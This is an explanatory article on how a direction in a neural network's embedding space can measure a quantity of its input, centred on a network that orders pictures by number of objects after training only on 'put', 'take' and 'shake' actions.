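# Reading Quantities from Learned Embeddings: How a Direction in a Neural Network Can Measure a Property of Its Input

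## What an embedding axis is and what would make it a quantity

A neural network computes its answer in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using weights set during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list representing an input at a given layer is the input's *embedding* at that layer. A photograph might enter an image network as 150,000 pixel values and leave a late layer as 768 numbers, none of which is labeled.

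Researchers have found that position along a single direction in embedding space sometimes rises steadily with a property of the input, such as the age of a face, the size of a crowd or the year a historical figure died. In one small network, trained only to distinguish the actions "put", "take" and "shake", the embeddings ordered pictures by the number of objects in them. Properties like these, which come in amounts, are *quantities*. A direction that tracks a quantity resembles the scale on a thermometer, and the question is when we are justified in using it to measure that quantity.

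### From a list of numbers to a coordinate

An embedding of *d* numbers is a point, or vector, *z* in a space of *d* dimensions. An *axis* is a fixed direction in that space, written as a vector *v* of length 1. The position of an input along the axis is its *coordinate*, the sum of the products of matching entries:

s = v·z = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + v_d z_d

Suppose a toy network turns a picture of two objects into (1, 2, 7) and a picture of five objects into (2, 5, 1). Take the axis v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The two-object picture gets the coordinate 0.6×1 + 0.8×2 + 0×7 = 2.2, and the five-object picture gets 0.6×2 + 0.8×5 + 0×1 = 5.2. The third entries, where the two embeddings differ most, have no effect because the axis has a 0 there. The coordinates are close to the object counts only by coincidence, because of the numbers chosen for this example.

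Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, strictly define an ordering axis as one where an image's coordinate is at least as large as another's whenever it has at least as much of the attribute. Thousands of real photographs are unlikely to satisfy this without exception, so in practice they score how close an axis comes to the correct order on images not used to find it.

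The usual way to find an axis is to fit a *linear probe*. Without changing the network, the researcher collects embeddings of inputs whose true amount *q* is known and fits a weighted sum, q̂ = w·z + b, to those amounts. Dividing *w* by its length gives the axis. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fitted such probes to embeddings from Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, to predict latitude and longitude from the names of places, and dates from the names of people and works. They minimised the squared error plus a penalty on large weights, λ‖w‖². The penalty matters because Llama-2 embeddings have between 4,096 and 8,192 entries, so a probe without it could easily memorise its examples.

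### Getting the order right and getting the amount right

Two scores recur throughout this literature, and they answer different questions. *Forward R²* is the share of the quantity's variance that the probe predicts:

R² = 1 − Σ(q − q̂)² / Σ(q − q̄)²

where q̄ is the average amount. A score of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no improvement on always guessing the average. On new inputs the score can even fall below 0. *Rank correlation*, in Spearman's version, discards the amounts: it replaces each coordinate and each true amount by its place in line and correlates the places. It runs from −1, for a fully reversed order, to 1, for a perfect match.

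Five pictures are enough to pull the two apart.

| Objects in the picture | Coordinate | Estimate from the best straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.08 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.31 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.54 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 14 | 5.31 |

The coordinates rise whenever the count rises, so the axis sorts the pictures perfectly and the rank correlation is exactly 1. But forward R² is only 0.69, because the squared errors of the straight-line estimates add up to 3.08, while the squared deviations of the counts from their average of 3 add up to 10. The line estimates between two and three objects for every picture that contains one to four, so the axis is close to useless for counting objects in four of the five pictures.

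The same gap appears in real models. Gurnee and Tegmark probed the full embeddings of the largest Llama-2 model and got a forward R² of 0.91 for places around the world, 0.84 for the death years of historical figures and 0.36 for places within New York City. When they restricted the probe to the few directions along which the embeddings vary most and gradually added more, rank correlation rose much faster than R². They interpret this to mean that a few directions already contain the order, while the probe needs many more parameters to convert the model's own coordinates into degrees and years.

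A high forward R² is weaker evidence than it looks. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, obtained values near 1 from wide networks with random, untrained weights. Among other checks, they propose *reverse R²*, the share of the embedding's variance that is a linear function of the quantity.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the expectation that such directions exist. It grew out of work on words. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that the vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", is very close to the vector for "queen", as if adding a fixed vector changed male to female. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the hypothesis its best-known form, in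 which each feature of the input has its own direction W_i and the embedding is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where x_i is the strength of feature *i*. Chris Olah, a co-author, later wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that this wording had conflated two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly, meaning that they combine by addition and grow in intensity by scaling. He thought the second claim was deeper.

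The phrase has since become very common and is used loosely. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 2 new papers using it in 2022 and 447 in 2025. The strong version, that networks represent *all* features as directions, already has counterexamples, such as days of the week, which lie on a circle. The weak version, that they represent *some* features this way, is nearly impossible to refute, because finding a feature that isn't a direction doesn't rule out others that are. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset for every claim. In one of their examples, the choice of feature made a large difference. Probes on a network trained on records of the board game Othello reached only 62 to 75% accuracy at telling black pieces from white, but 99% at telling the current player's pieces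 from the opponent's.

The earliest use of the phrase that the survey traces is from 1976, when it referred to a hypothesis in cognitive science that people encode numerical samples along an imaginary number line. The modern tests, however, started with yes-or-no concepts. Gurnee and Tegmark remarked in 2023 that the existing evidence was almost always for binary or categorical features.

Part of the reason is convenience. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023), now a standard reference, considers only binary concepts "for simplicity of exposition". A binary concept comes with pairs, such as king and queen, and subtracting one embedding from the other gives a candidate direction. The researcher then only has to check that other pairs give roughly the same direction. There is only one step between the two values, so the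 researcher doesn't have to check whether steps are even. A follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), extended the account to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal, but these are still categories.

Separating categories is not enough to measure an amount. Suppose a network's embeddings for one, two and three objects are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A linear classifier can separate each number from the other two perfectly, and a probe with weights (1, 2, 3) returns the correct count. But a probe with weights (2, 3, 1) just as exactly puts the numbers in the order three, one, two. The embeddings distinguish the three numbers, but their order comes from the person fitting the probe. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes a related distinction between concepts whose values a linear classifier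 can separate and concepts for which the same change of value always moves the embedding in a consistent direction. For numeric attributes, such as Karl Popper's birth year of 1902, *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) adds the requirement that the value change monotonically, always up or always down, along the direction.

### Why the raw coordinate has no unit, zero or sign of its own

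Even if an axis keeps the order, its coordinates are not in objects, years or any other unit. A short calculation shows why.

Let the next layer be affine, which means that it computes weighted sums and adds constants: y = Wz + b. Now choose any number *c* other than zero and any vector *t*, and replace every embedding *z* by z′ = cz + t. Replace the weights by W′ = W/c and the constants by b′ = b − Wt/c. The layer then computes

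W′z′ + b′ = (W/c)(cz + t) + b − Wt/c = Wz + b

which is what it computed before. Every output of the network is unchanged for every possible input. The coordinate along the axis, however, has gone from s to cs + v·t.

In the toy example, setting c = 10 turns the coordinates 2.2 and 5.2 into 22 and 52, so the unit was arbitrary. Subtracting 100 from the original coordinates gives −97.8 and −94.8, so the zero was arbitrary too. Setting c = −1 gives −2.2 and −5.2, which puts the five-object picture below the two-object picture. An observer could not tell from the network's behaviour which of these versions is right.

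The freedom is wider than stretching and shifting. Elhage and colleagues point out that applying a random linear transformation to a word embedding, and its inverse to the weights that follow, gives an identical model. Park and colleagues derive a similar result for the last layer of a language model, because training depends on the embeddings only through the probabilities of the next word. These probabilities stay the same under any invertible linear transformation of the embeddings, provided that the vectors on the output side change to match. But the last step in their model adds no constants that could cancel a shift of the embeddings, so a shift would in general change the probabilities. Many other layers apply a nonlinear function to each number separately, often one that sets negative values to zero. An embedding read just after such a function can still be rescaled by a positive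 factor, but in general it can't be shifted or have its sign changed.

A probe's reading can stay the same when the embedding's coordinates change, provided the probe is converted to match. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the rule. If the embedding z changes to Az + t, with *A* an invertible matrix, then the weights w′ = A⁻ᵀw and the constant b′ = b − w′·t return the old value. So "this picture contains about five objects" can be a fact about what the network computes, while "this picture sits at 5.2" depends on how the network is written down. Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training yields one particular set of weights, whose geometry is real, but they hold that a researcher who reports that geometry has described a single training run until other runs show the same thing.

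### Three kinds of scale

The distinction between meaningful numbers and artifacts of notation is much older than neural networks. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation could be measured, and after seven years of debate its members still disagreed about what measurement was. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) suggested asking how the numbers on a scale can be changed without losing the information they carry. The fewer changes a scale allows, the more its numbers mean. Apart from numbers used only as names, he distinguished three types of scale.

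| Scale | Everyday example | What has meaning | Changes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Order | Any increasing function |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | Order and differences | x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 |
| Ratio | Length in inches or feet | Order, differences and ratios | x′ = ax, with a > 0 |

Length is measured on a ratio scale, so a 20-inch plank is twice as long as a 10-inch plank in any unit. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales. A day at 20 °C is not twice as warm as a day at 10 °C, because the same temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. Calendar dates also form an interval scale, while durations form a ratio scale. Stevens considered counting things such as eggs, pennies and apples the foremost example of a ratio scale.

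The changes allowed on an interval scale, ax + b, have the same form as the changes that leave a network's outputs alone. The calculation shows how far the network fixes the coordinate, but an interval scale also requires equal steps along the axis to correspond to equal steps in the amount, which has to be checked against data. The axis in the five-picture table fails this check, since the step from four objects to five is eleven times as long as the step from three to four. That axis gives an ordinal reading of a quantity that itself has a ratio scale. Rank correlation tests only for an ordinal reading, because any increasing function of the coordinate leaves it unchanged. A high forward R² from a single axis supports an interval reading over the range tested, with the probe's labels supplying the unit and the zero. For a ratio reading, one point on the axis would also have to correspond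 to none of the quantity, and this need not be the point where the coordinate is 0.

### The work in order

A researcher who suspects that a direction in a network measures a quantity must first find the axis and check it on inputs that weren't used to find it. The next step is to determine the axis's shape, since embeddings can trace a curve or a circle as the quantity grows. In Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, for instance, the embeddings of a simulated car at successive positions on a hill form a bent curve, so measuring straight across a bend gives the wrong distance along it. Once the shape is clear, the researcher can calibrate the axis by fitting a function that converts coordinates into amounts in stated units.

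A well-calibrated axis may still track the wrong property. More objects usually cover more of a picture, so an axis that tracks covered area instead of number could pass every check so far. The researcher therefore has to rule out such alternatives, then test the axis on unfamiliar kinds of input, such as handwritten digits or raised fingers instead of scattered objects. The next step is to test whether the network uses the quantity, which Lee and colleagues insist is a separate question from whether a probe can read it. This requires an *intervention*, which means changing the embedding and observing what happens to the output. Only then can the researcher decide what to claim, and for which model, layer, quantity and range of inputs.

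## A worked case: a network that orders pictures by number of objects

The network that lined up pictures by number of objects comes from a study of how people acquire a sense of number. In *A number sense as an emergent property of the manipulating brain*, Kondapaneni and Perona (2024) ask whether a child could learn to recognise amounts simply by handling small objects. They imagine a child with some toys and a bowl. The child can put a toy into the bowl, take one out, or shake the bowl to move the toys around without spilling any. The child sees the bowl before and after each action and knows from its own movements which action it performed.

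The network gets the same information. It receives one picture from before the action and one from after, and must identify the action. During training it also receives the correct answer, which serves the same purpose as the signal from the child's motor system. It never receives the number of objects in a picture.

### The pictures and the network

The pictures are 244 by 244 pixels and show randomly scattered squares at least 3 pixels apart. Each training sequence starts from an empty picture and continues with random actions. The sequences never contain a "take" from an empty scene or a "put" that would add a fourth object, so every training picture contains between zero and three squares. Objects can move during any action, so the network can't get the answer by looking for the one spot where something has appeared or disappeared.

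Kondapaneni and Perona ran the experiment with two sets of pictures. For Model A, all squares were 15 pixels wide and had full contrast, so the network could infer the number of squares from a picture's average brightness. For Model B, the squares were between 10 and 30 pixels wide, with contrasts from 9.8% to 100%. The largest square had nine times the area of the smallest, so one square could cover more area than several others combined. Size and contrast also changed from one picture to the next, so the same three squares could be larger or fainter after a shake.

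Each picture passes through a feature extractor, a stack of layers that turns it into an embedding. The network has two copies of the extractor, one for each picture, which share all their weights. This arrangement is called a Siamese network, and it gives a picture the same embedding whether it comes before or after the action. The first three layers came from AlexNet, an image classifier already trained on labelled photographs, and stayed fixed. The network therefore started with some learned visual features, but AlexNet had been trained to recognise categories rather than to count.

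The second part of the network, the action classifier, has only two layers. It compares the two embeddings and gives a probability for each action. A diagram in the supplement to an earlier draft (Kondapaneni and Perona, 2022) shows the classifier taking six numbers when each embedding has two. A minus sign suggests that the other two numbers are the difference between the embeddings.

Training adjusts the extractor and the classifier together to reduce −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct action. This penalty is about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. Training used 162,000 pairs of pictures in total and took at most 20 minutes on a single graphics card.

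### Success up to three objects

On new pictures with up to three objects, both models misclassified the action less than 1% of the time. Model B made more errors than Model A, as expected given its harder pictures. Beyond three objects, both models made more errors as the number of objects grew. Kondapaneni and Perona conclude that the network has "little ability" to generalise its task to numbers of objects it hasn't seen, which they describe as a well-known weakness of supervised learning.

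As a classifier, the network was unremarkable and had a narrow range, but the researchers also studied its embeddings. They generated 150 pictures for each number of objects from 0 to 30, or 4,650 in total, and passed them through the trained feature extractor. Most of their experiments used embeddings of two numbers, so each picture could be plotted as a point on a plane.

The points formed a thin line, though they could have spread over the whole plane. The empty picture was at one end and the pictures of 30 objects were at the other. Pictures lay along this *embedding line* in almost perfect order of number, although the network had never seen more than three objects in a picture in training. Kondapaneni and Perona stopped at 30, so they don't know where the order breaks down. Their evidence for the order is a colour-coded plot and a comparison test, and they give no rank correlation.

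They tried embeddings of 2 to 256 numbers and found a line each time. The size of the embedding had little effect on how well the network named the actions.

### Measuring how straight the line is

Kondapaneni and Perona could not inspect a 256-dimensional plot by eye, so they used the residual of a *rank-1 approximation* to measure how close the embeddings came to a straight line.

Write the embeddings as a table *X*, with one row for each picture and one column for each entry of the embedding, and subtract from each column its average. A standard method, singular value decomposition, finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most after that, and so on. Each direction comes with a singular value, σ₁, σ₂, σ₃ and so on in decreasing order, which measures the amount of variation along it. Setting every singular value except the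 first to zero gives *X*₁, the closest possible table in which all pictures lie on one straight line. The residual is the size of what this leaves out, relative to the whole:

residual = ‖X − X₁‖ / ‖X‖ = √(σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

Here ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. A residual of 0 means a perfectly straight line.

If three pictures have the centred embeddings (−3, 0.1), (0, −0.2) and (3, 0.1), nearly all the variation is in the first entry. The squares of the first entries add up to 18 and those of the second entries to 0.06, so the residual is √0.06 / √18.06, or 5.8%.

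Kondapaneni and Perona trained one network at each of four larger sizes. The last column of the table shows the squared residual, which is the share of the embeddings' variance that lies off the line.

| Numbers in the embedding | Residual | Variance off the line |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.70% | 0.005% |
| 16 | 2.23% | 0.050% |
| 64 | 2.77% | 0.077% |
| 256 | 2.24% | 0.050% |

These values are very small. If the embeddings for 0 to 30 objects were evenly spaced, a residual of 2.24% would correspond to a typical sideways deviation of about a fifth of the distance between neighbouring embeddings. Although the embeddings have 256 dimensions, they vary almost entirely along one.

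The residual doesn't show whether the pictures are in order, however, because shuffling them along the line would leave it unchanged. It can also be low when the line bends. Kondapaneni and Perona retrained Model B thirty times, with new random starting weights and new pictures. In the supplement to their 2022 draft, they classify 21 of the plots as straight lines, six as lines with a slight kink, and three as having a large kink or two kinks. They treat a residual below 4% as a sign of an approximately straight line, yet all thirty runs had residuals of 2.6% or less, including the nine with kinks. The residuals for 16, 64 and 256 dimensions are near the top of this range or above it, so they don't rule out a kink either.

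Two variations tested how much the line depends on details of the training. In one, the squares' size changed by at most 3 pixels between pictures, and their contrast changed only slightly. Most runs still gave a nearly straight line, but three out of thirty had residuals of 4.7%, 7.4% and 8.9%. In the other, a single "put" or "take" could move anywhere from zero to three objects. Residuals stayed below 2% in all eight runs, though pictures with different small numbers of objects were less cleanly separated. The line can therefore form even when actions don't always change the count by exactly one.

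### Separate clusters for the first few numbers

Near the empty end of the line, the embeddings form separate clusters, one for each number of objects. All the empty pictures are identical, so the cluster for zero is a single point. To avoid relying on visual judgment to identify the clusters, Kondapaneni and Perona applied HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points separated by sparser regions. It uses no labels and doesn't require the number of groups to be set in advance.

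In the run that Kondapaneni and Perona display, each number from 0 to 6 got its own cluster, with very few mistakes, and the pictures with more objects merged into large groups. Elsewhere in the paper, they put the limit for separate clusters at between five and eight. Human vision has a similar limit. People can recognise the exact number of objects in a small group at a glance, which psychologists call subitizing, but without counting they can only estimate the number in a larger group. Kondapaneni and Perona suggest that both abilities could draw on the same embedding, with clusters providing exact recognition and position along the line providing the estimate.

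The clusters depend on one setting, the smallest number of points that HDBSCAN accepts as a cluster. The first few clusters were the same for any setting from 5 to 95. Above 95, the algorithm found only three clusters, for zero, one and more than one object. Kondapaneni and Perona call their clustering method "essentially *parameter-free*", which is fair for the wide range they tried, but the separate cluster for two objects disappears above 95 even though there are 150 pictures of two objects.

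The actions link the clusters in a second way. In the supplement to the published paper, Kondapaneni and Perona (2024) draw an arrow from the embedding before each "put" to the embedding after it. These arrows lead from zero to one, two and three, and the arrows for "take" lead back. Within the training range, one can therefore recover the order of the numbers from the actions without using position along the line.

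### Which picture has more objects?

The clearest evidence of order beyond three objects comes from a test borrowed from experiments on human vision, in which an observer sees two pictures and says which has more objects. Kondapaneni and Perona compared the two pictures' coordinates along the line and took the picture with the higher coordinate as the network's answer. This required no further training, whereas researchers in earlier studies had trained a separate classifier to compare sets and then tested it on the same range of numbers.

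In the main version, one picture always contained 16 objects and the other contained anywhere from 0 to 30. Kondapaneni and Perona plotted how often the second picture came out as having more objects. A perfect observer's curve would jump from 0 to 1 at 16. The network's curve rises gradually because the network makes mistakes when the numbers are close. It looks much like a curve from ten human subjects in an earlier experiment, though Kondapaneni and Perona describe the match as qualitative, and it covers only one reference number.

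Comparing 16 objects with 18 is hard for people and for the network. The supplement includes a set of pictures with 14, 16 and 18 objects. Their coordinates, converted into numbers of objects, were 12.82, 14.01 and 16.60. All three are too low, but they are in the right order, even though the picture with the fewest objects was the brightest and the one with the most was the dimmest. This set was part of a wider check on brightness and area, which found no large bias from either.

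The comparison uses only which coordinate is higher, so it ranks pictures by number of objects without giving the number itself. Kondapaneni and Perona also estimate the number, using the distance between the clusters for zero objects and one object as the unit.

### The trained task fails where the ordering survives

The network can order pictures by number of objects up to 30, although it wasn't trained to do this. It isn't obvious how this fits with its results on naming actions, the task it was trained on, where it gets worse as soon as a fourth object appears.

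Part of the difference comes from the tests. To recognise a "put", the classifier has to detect a change of one object, whereas a comparison between 16 and 20 can be correct despite an error of a few objects. An order can also be nearly perfect even if many neighbours are swapped. Once the embeddings of neighbouring numbers start to overlap, at around seven objects, no classifier that sees only the embeddings could recognise every "put".

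This can't explain the errors at four, five or six objects, though. The clusters there are still separate, so the embeddings contain enough information to distinguish a "put" from a "shake". But the classifier was trained only on embeddings from the stretch of the line between zero and three, so there is no reason to expect it to distinguish them correctly further along. When Kondapaneni and Perona raised the training limit to five or eight objects, the errors at those numbers fell, which also suggests that the limited training range is the cause.

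A researcher who looked only at this network's accuracy would therefore have missed most of what its embeddings contain. We still have to explain why the feature extractor, which was also trained on pictures of at most three objects, keeps placing pictures with more objects further along the same line. The explanation must lie in what the training rewarded.

### What kind of supervision the network had

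Kondapaneni and Perona changed their account of this between versions of the paper, which they first posted in December 2020 and last revised in March 2024 (Kondapaneni and Perona, 2020). Their November 2022 draft already includes the experiments with Models A and B, but there they present the experiments as evidence that a sense of number can develop "without teacher supervision" (Kondapaneni and Perona, 2022). They call naming actions an "unrelated task" and say that "a teacher is not needed".

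Kondapaneni and Perona dropped these claims from the published version. They conclude there that important aspects of a facility with numbers "may be learned with supervision from a simple pre-training task", no longer using the word "unrelated". They now say that the actions supervise a comparison between two sets of objects.

A "put" label means that the second picture has more objects than the first, a "take" label that it has fewer, and a "shake" label that the number is the same. The network never receives a count, but because the labels show which picture has more objects, it is less surprising that the network learns to order pictures by number than that the order holds up to thirty objects after training on comparisons among only zero, one, two and three.

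In the published paper, Kondapaneni and Perona also limit what their result implies about child development. They assume the learner can already tell its own actions apart, and say their work "sheds no light" on whether a child could learn to handle objects without supervision and before recognising numbers.

### Later models that learn number through action

Later researchers have also connected number with action, but they have generally taught their networks more directly. The closest comparison is *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (2026), in which Shangguan, Di Nuovo and Cangelosi had a robot arm with a camera on its wrist visit up to ten balls in turn. They trained a network to give the running count and predict the arm's next position. Unlike the "put" and "take" network, it received the correct count as a label.

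Adding the arm's movements helped the network learn from less data. With a tenth of the training data, the best network counted with 96.8% accuracy. Shangguan and colleagues compare this with 60.6% for a network that had only the pictures, but that is one of their weaker baselines. Another pictures-only network, which hadn't first learned from photographs, reached 77.9%, so the advantage is closer to 19 percentage points than 36. With all the training data, the advantage shrinks to about two points.

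Learning with movements also affected the geometry. After pretraining on photographs, the visual part of the network that learned with movements arranged the numbers along a line. In the vision-only networks they formed a U, which can bring one and ten close together. Shangguan and colleagues then randomly reassigned the arm positions among the training examples, so that the positions no longer matched the pictures, and counting accuracy barely changed (96.6% instead of 96.8%). They conclude that having a second task to learn helps the network, whatever the movements are. The line may therefore not be evidence that action itself straightens the representation of number.

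Action plays a different role in Kondapaneni and Perona's experiment. There, the action labels are the only source of information about number, so shuffling them would remove what the network learns from. In the robot experiment, the count labels supply that information with or without the movements. The robot study therefore neither confirms nor refutes the earlier result.

A network can represent number in more than one form. Shangguan and colleagues also examined the recurrent layers, which keep track of the count from one step to the next. The state of these layers rotates as the robot counts, and the angle at which it stops grows by about 30.6° with each additional object. Someone who looked only for a straight axis in these layers could miss much of this pattern.

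Information about movement matters much more in *Zero-shot counting with a dual-stream neural network model*. Thompson, Sheahan and colleagues (2024) built a network that takes in a picture through a series of glimpses, as the eye does, and receives both the contents of each glimpse and where it was aimed. They trained it with count labels on pictures of one to five letters, then tested it on unfamiliar letters and brightness levels. It was right 97.1% of the time, against 63.0% for a standard image network given the whole picture at once. When they removed the information about where the glimpses were aimed, accuracy fell to 48.0%. This work extends counting to new kinds of objects, while Kondapaneni and Perona extended it to a wider range of numbers using only squares.

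In *Exploring Early Number Abilities With Multimodal Transformers*, Hein and Diepold (2024) used video demonstrations to train a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. Its 35 tasks, which included touching every object once and choosing the larger of two sets, were based on tests for young children. The trained network's comparisons depended on the size of the numbers and the distance between them, as people's do. This resembles the gradual curve in the comparison test, but this transformer's training included tasks that explicitly asked for the larger set.

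The strongest reason for doubt comes from agents that learn by reward. In *Discerning Quantity*, Donnelly and Keedwell (2026) placed two kinds of learning agent in a three-dimensional virtual world and let them choose between larger and smaller groups of rewards. Neither learned to choose the larger group reliably, and both tended to settle on the first behaviour that brought any reward. The agents had little or no training beforehand, and the study measured their choices, not their internal representations, so an ordering by number could have existed without affecting behaviour. The task also gave them less need to compare quantities, because an agent that gets a reward from either group can do reasonably well without comparing them, whereas a network that has to tell "put" from "take" must make a comparison.

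## Ask what in the training could produce the axis

A training task forces a property on a network if every network that performs the task perfectly must have that property. Other properties of the embeddings come from other sources, such as the starting weights, the architecture, the training method or the mix of examples. This matters for measurement because a forced property should reappear in any new network trained to do the task well, while an unforced one may disappear when a detail of the training changes.

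The labels "put", "take" and "shake" don't force the network to arrange pictures by number, even though they indicate which of two pictures has more objects.

### What put, take and shake force

The argument in this subsection is this reference's own, not Kondapaneni and Perona's. A feature extractor could keep only the remainder after dividing the number of objects by 3. Pictures with 0, 3, 6 or 30 objects would then all get the same embedding, and so would pictures with 1, 4 or 28. The actions would change the remainder as follows.

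| Remainder before | After "put" | After "take" | After "shake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In each row, the three actions lead to three different remainders, so the remainders before and after always identify the action. Dividing by 2 wouldn't work, since "put" and "take" would both turn odd into even and even into odd. This code solves the task for every count, including those above three, where the real network failed. But it doesn't encode magnitude, so nobody could tell from the embedding whether a picture has one object or 28. The real classifier has two layers and receives both embeddings, so in principle it could learn the nine combinations in the table.

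A more limited classifier changes the answer. Suppose it receives only the difference between the two coordinates along one axis, Δ = s(after) − s(before), and compares it with a threshold τ greater than zero. It answers "put" if Δ is above τ, "take" if Δ is below −τ, and "shake" otherwise. If s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the coordinates of any pictures with zero to three objects, perfect performance requires

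s₁ − s₀ > τ,  s₂ − s₁ > τ,  s₃ − s₂ > τ

So s₀ < s₁ < s₂ < s₃, and with this classifier the labels do force order. The remainder code fails here because its three "put" differences, s₁ − s₀, s₂ − s₁ and s₀ − s₂, add up to zero and can't all be positive. The "shake" label also means that two pictures with the same number of objects can't be more than τ apart. Each number therefore occupies a stretch no longer than τ, with a gap longer than τ before the next, which would account for separate clusters from zero to three.

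The task still doesn't require equal spacing. With τ = 0.9, the coordinates 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0, 1, 5, 20 both give perfect answers. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, can favour even steps by discouraging length along the axis, but it is part of the training method, not the task. The labels also don't constrain pictures with four or more objects, which never appear in training, so they can't explain why those pictures fall in order from four to thirty.

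### Labels that carry an order of their own

Research on the last phase of training shows that the form of the labels strongly affects the geometry of the embeddings. When a network sorts inputs into *K* unordered classes, its last-layer embeddings tend to cluster tightly around the average of each class, and these averages end up equally far apart, with a cosine of −1/(K − 1) between any two. This is called neural collapse. A network that learned "one", "two" and "three" as unordered names would tend to put them at the corners of a triangle, with no number in the middle. *Ordinal Neural Collapse as a Representation Prior for Visual Navigation* (2026) cites a proof that when the classes are ranked, the averages instead fall on a single line in order of rank.

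Training on amounts has a stronger effect. In *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024) found that last-layer embeddings collapse onto as many directions as the target has numbers, so embeddings trained to predict a single quantity collapse onto a single direction. If the network's final weighted sum then gives the right amounts, position along that direction must be an affine function of the amount, so equal differences in amount are equal distances along it. They also show that the collapse doesn't happen without regularisation, the family of penalties that includes weight decay, so the task alone doesn't force the embeddings onto a line. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) reports that collapsed layers also keep the covariance structure of the target.

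The "put" and "take" network wasn't given ranked classes or amounts as training targets. Neural collapse might arrange its three actions in a triangle in the classifier's last layer, but that wouldn't determine the position of a single picture.

### Why one more object might always move the embedding the same way

An axis for number is only useful if adding a square moves the embedding in much the same direction whatever the squares' size or brightness. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, worked out how this kind of agreement develops during training. They consider two yes-or-no concepts, shape and colour, which give four classes: red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. Subtracting the average embedding of the red circles from that of the red squares gives one direction for shape, and doing the same for the blue classes gives another.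 They call the cosine of the angle between these two directions *abstraction*, α. It is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Two components of the variation among the classes determine α. One, λ_S, measures how strongly squares differ from circles. The other, λ_SC, measures the interaction of shape and colour, which is how strongly red squares and blue circles together differ from blue squares and red circles. With ν = λ_SC/λ_S, abstraction is (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). For a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear functions, Yang and colleagues solve the whole course of training exactly. It ends at

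α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

where ν_x comes from the raw inputs and ν_y from the targets. Suppose ν_x is 0.25 and ν_y is 0.04. The inputs then have an abstraction of 0.60, the targets 0.92, and the trained network 0.82. If either ratio is zero, the network reaches 1, so clean labels can make up for messy inputs.

Adding hidden layers moves the result towards the targets. With nine hidden layers instead of one, the same example ends at 0.91. Smaller starting weights don't change the endpoint, but they bring abstraction closer to 1 during training and keep it there longer. A network could therefore look perfectly abstract when training stops, even though further training would lower its abstraction. Small image networks trained on pictures of three-dimensional shapes followed the predicted trends for depth and starting weights.

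With a smooth S-shaped nonlinear function, the result stays close to the linear theory. With ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, the inputs matter more and the targets less. In the simplified ReLU case that Yang and colleagues solve, even perfectly clean targets do not bring abstraction to 1 when ν_x exceeds 1. They also prove that applying either function never raises a positive abstraction and generally lowers it. To test this in Gemma 4, an open language model, they removed the nonlinear function just before the layer they were reading. Abstraction rose for all 18 concepts they tried, such as the change from an English word to its Spanish equivalent, but probe accuracy on new examples improved by only about one percentage point on average.

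The action labels don't depend on the size or contrast of the squares, so by analogy they should favour a shared direction for "one more object". But each concept in the theory has only two values, so it doesn't predict whether three objects lie beyond two along that direction, or how far beyond. Yang and colleagues didn't test the theory on quantities.

### When training must recover the hidden quantity

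*Identifiability* theorems state when a network must recover the hidden variables that generated its inputs, and how much about those variables stays undetermined. For measurement, we hope to recover a quantity q up to an affine map, aq + b, which keeps equal steps in q equal and at worst reverses the order of its values.

Every such theorem needs assumptions. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that learning hidden factors from unlabelled data is impossible without inductive biases, or built-in preferences, on both the model and the data. For example, let a hidden quantity *u* be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let *u′* be *u* plus one half, going back to 0 on reaching 1, so that 0.2 becomes 0.7 and 0.7 becomes 0.2. Since *u′* is also spread evenly between 0 and 1, a picture generator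 that first undoes the shift produces exactly the same collection of pictures from *u′* as the original generator did from *u*. No number of pictures could settle which quantity is the real one. An inductive bias towards generators that change smoothly would exclude *u′*. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) cautions that the theorem doesn't make recovery hopeless in practice, since real data may have structure that a well-chosen bias can exploit.

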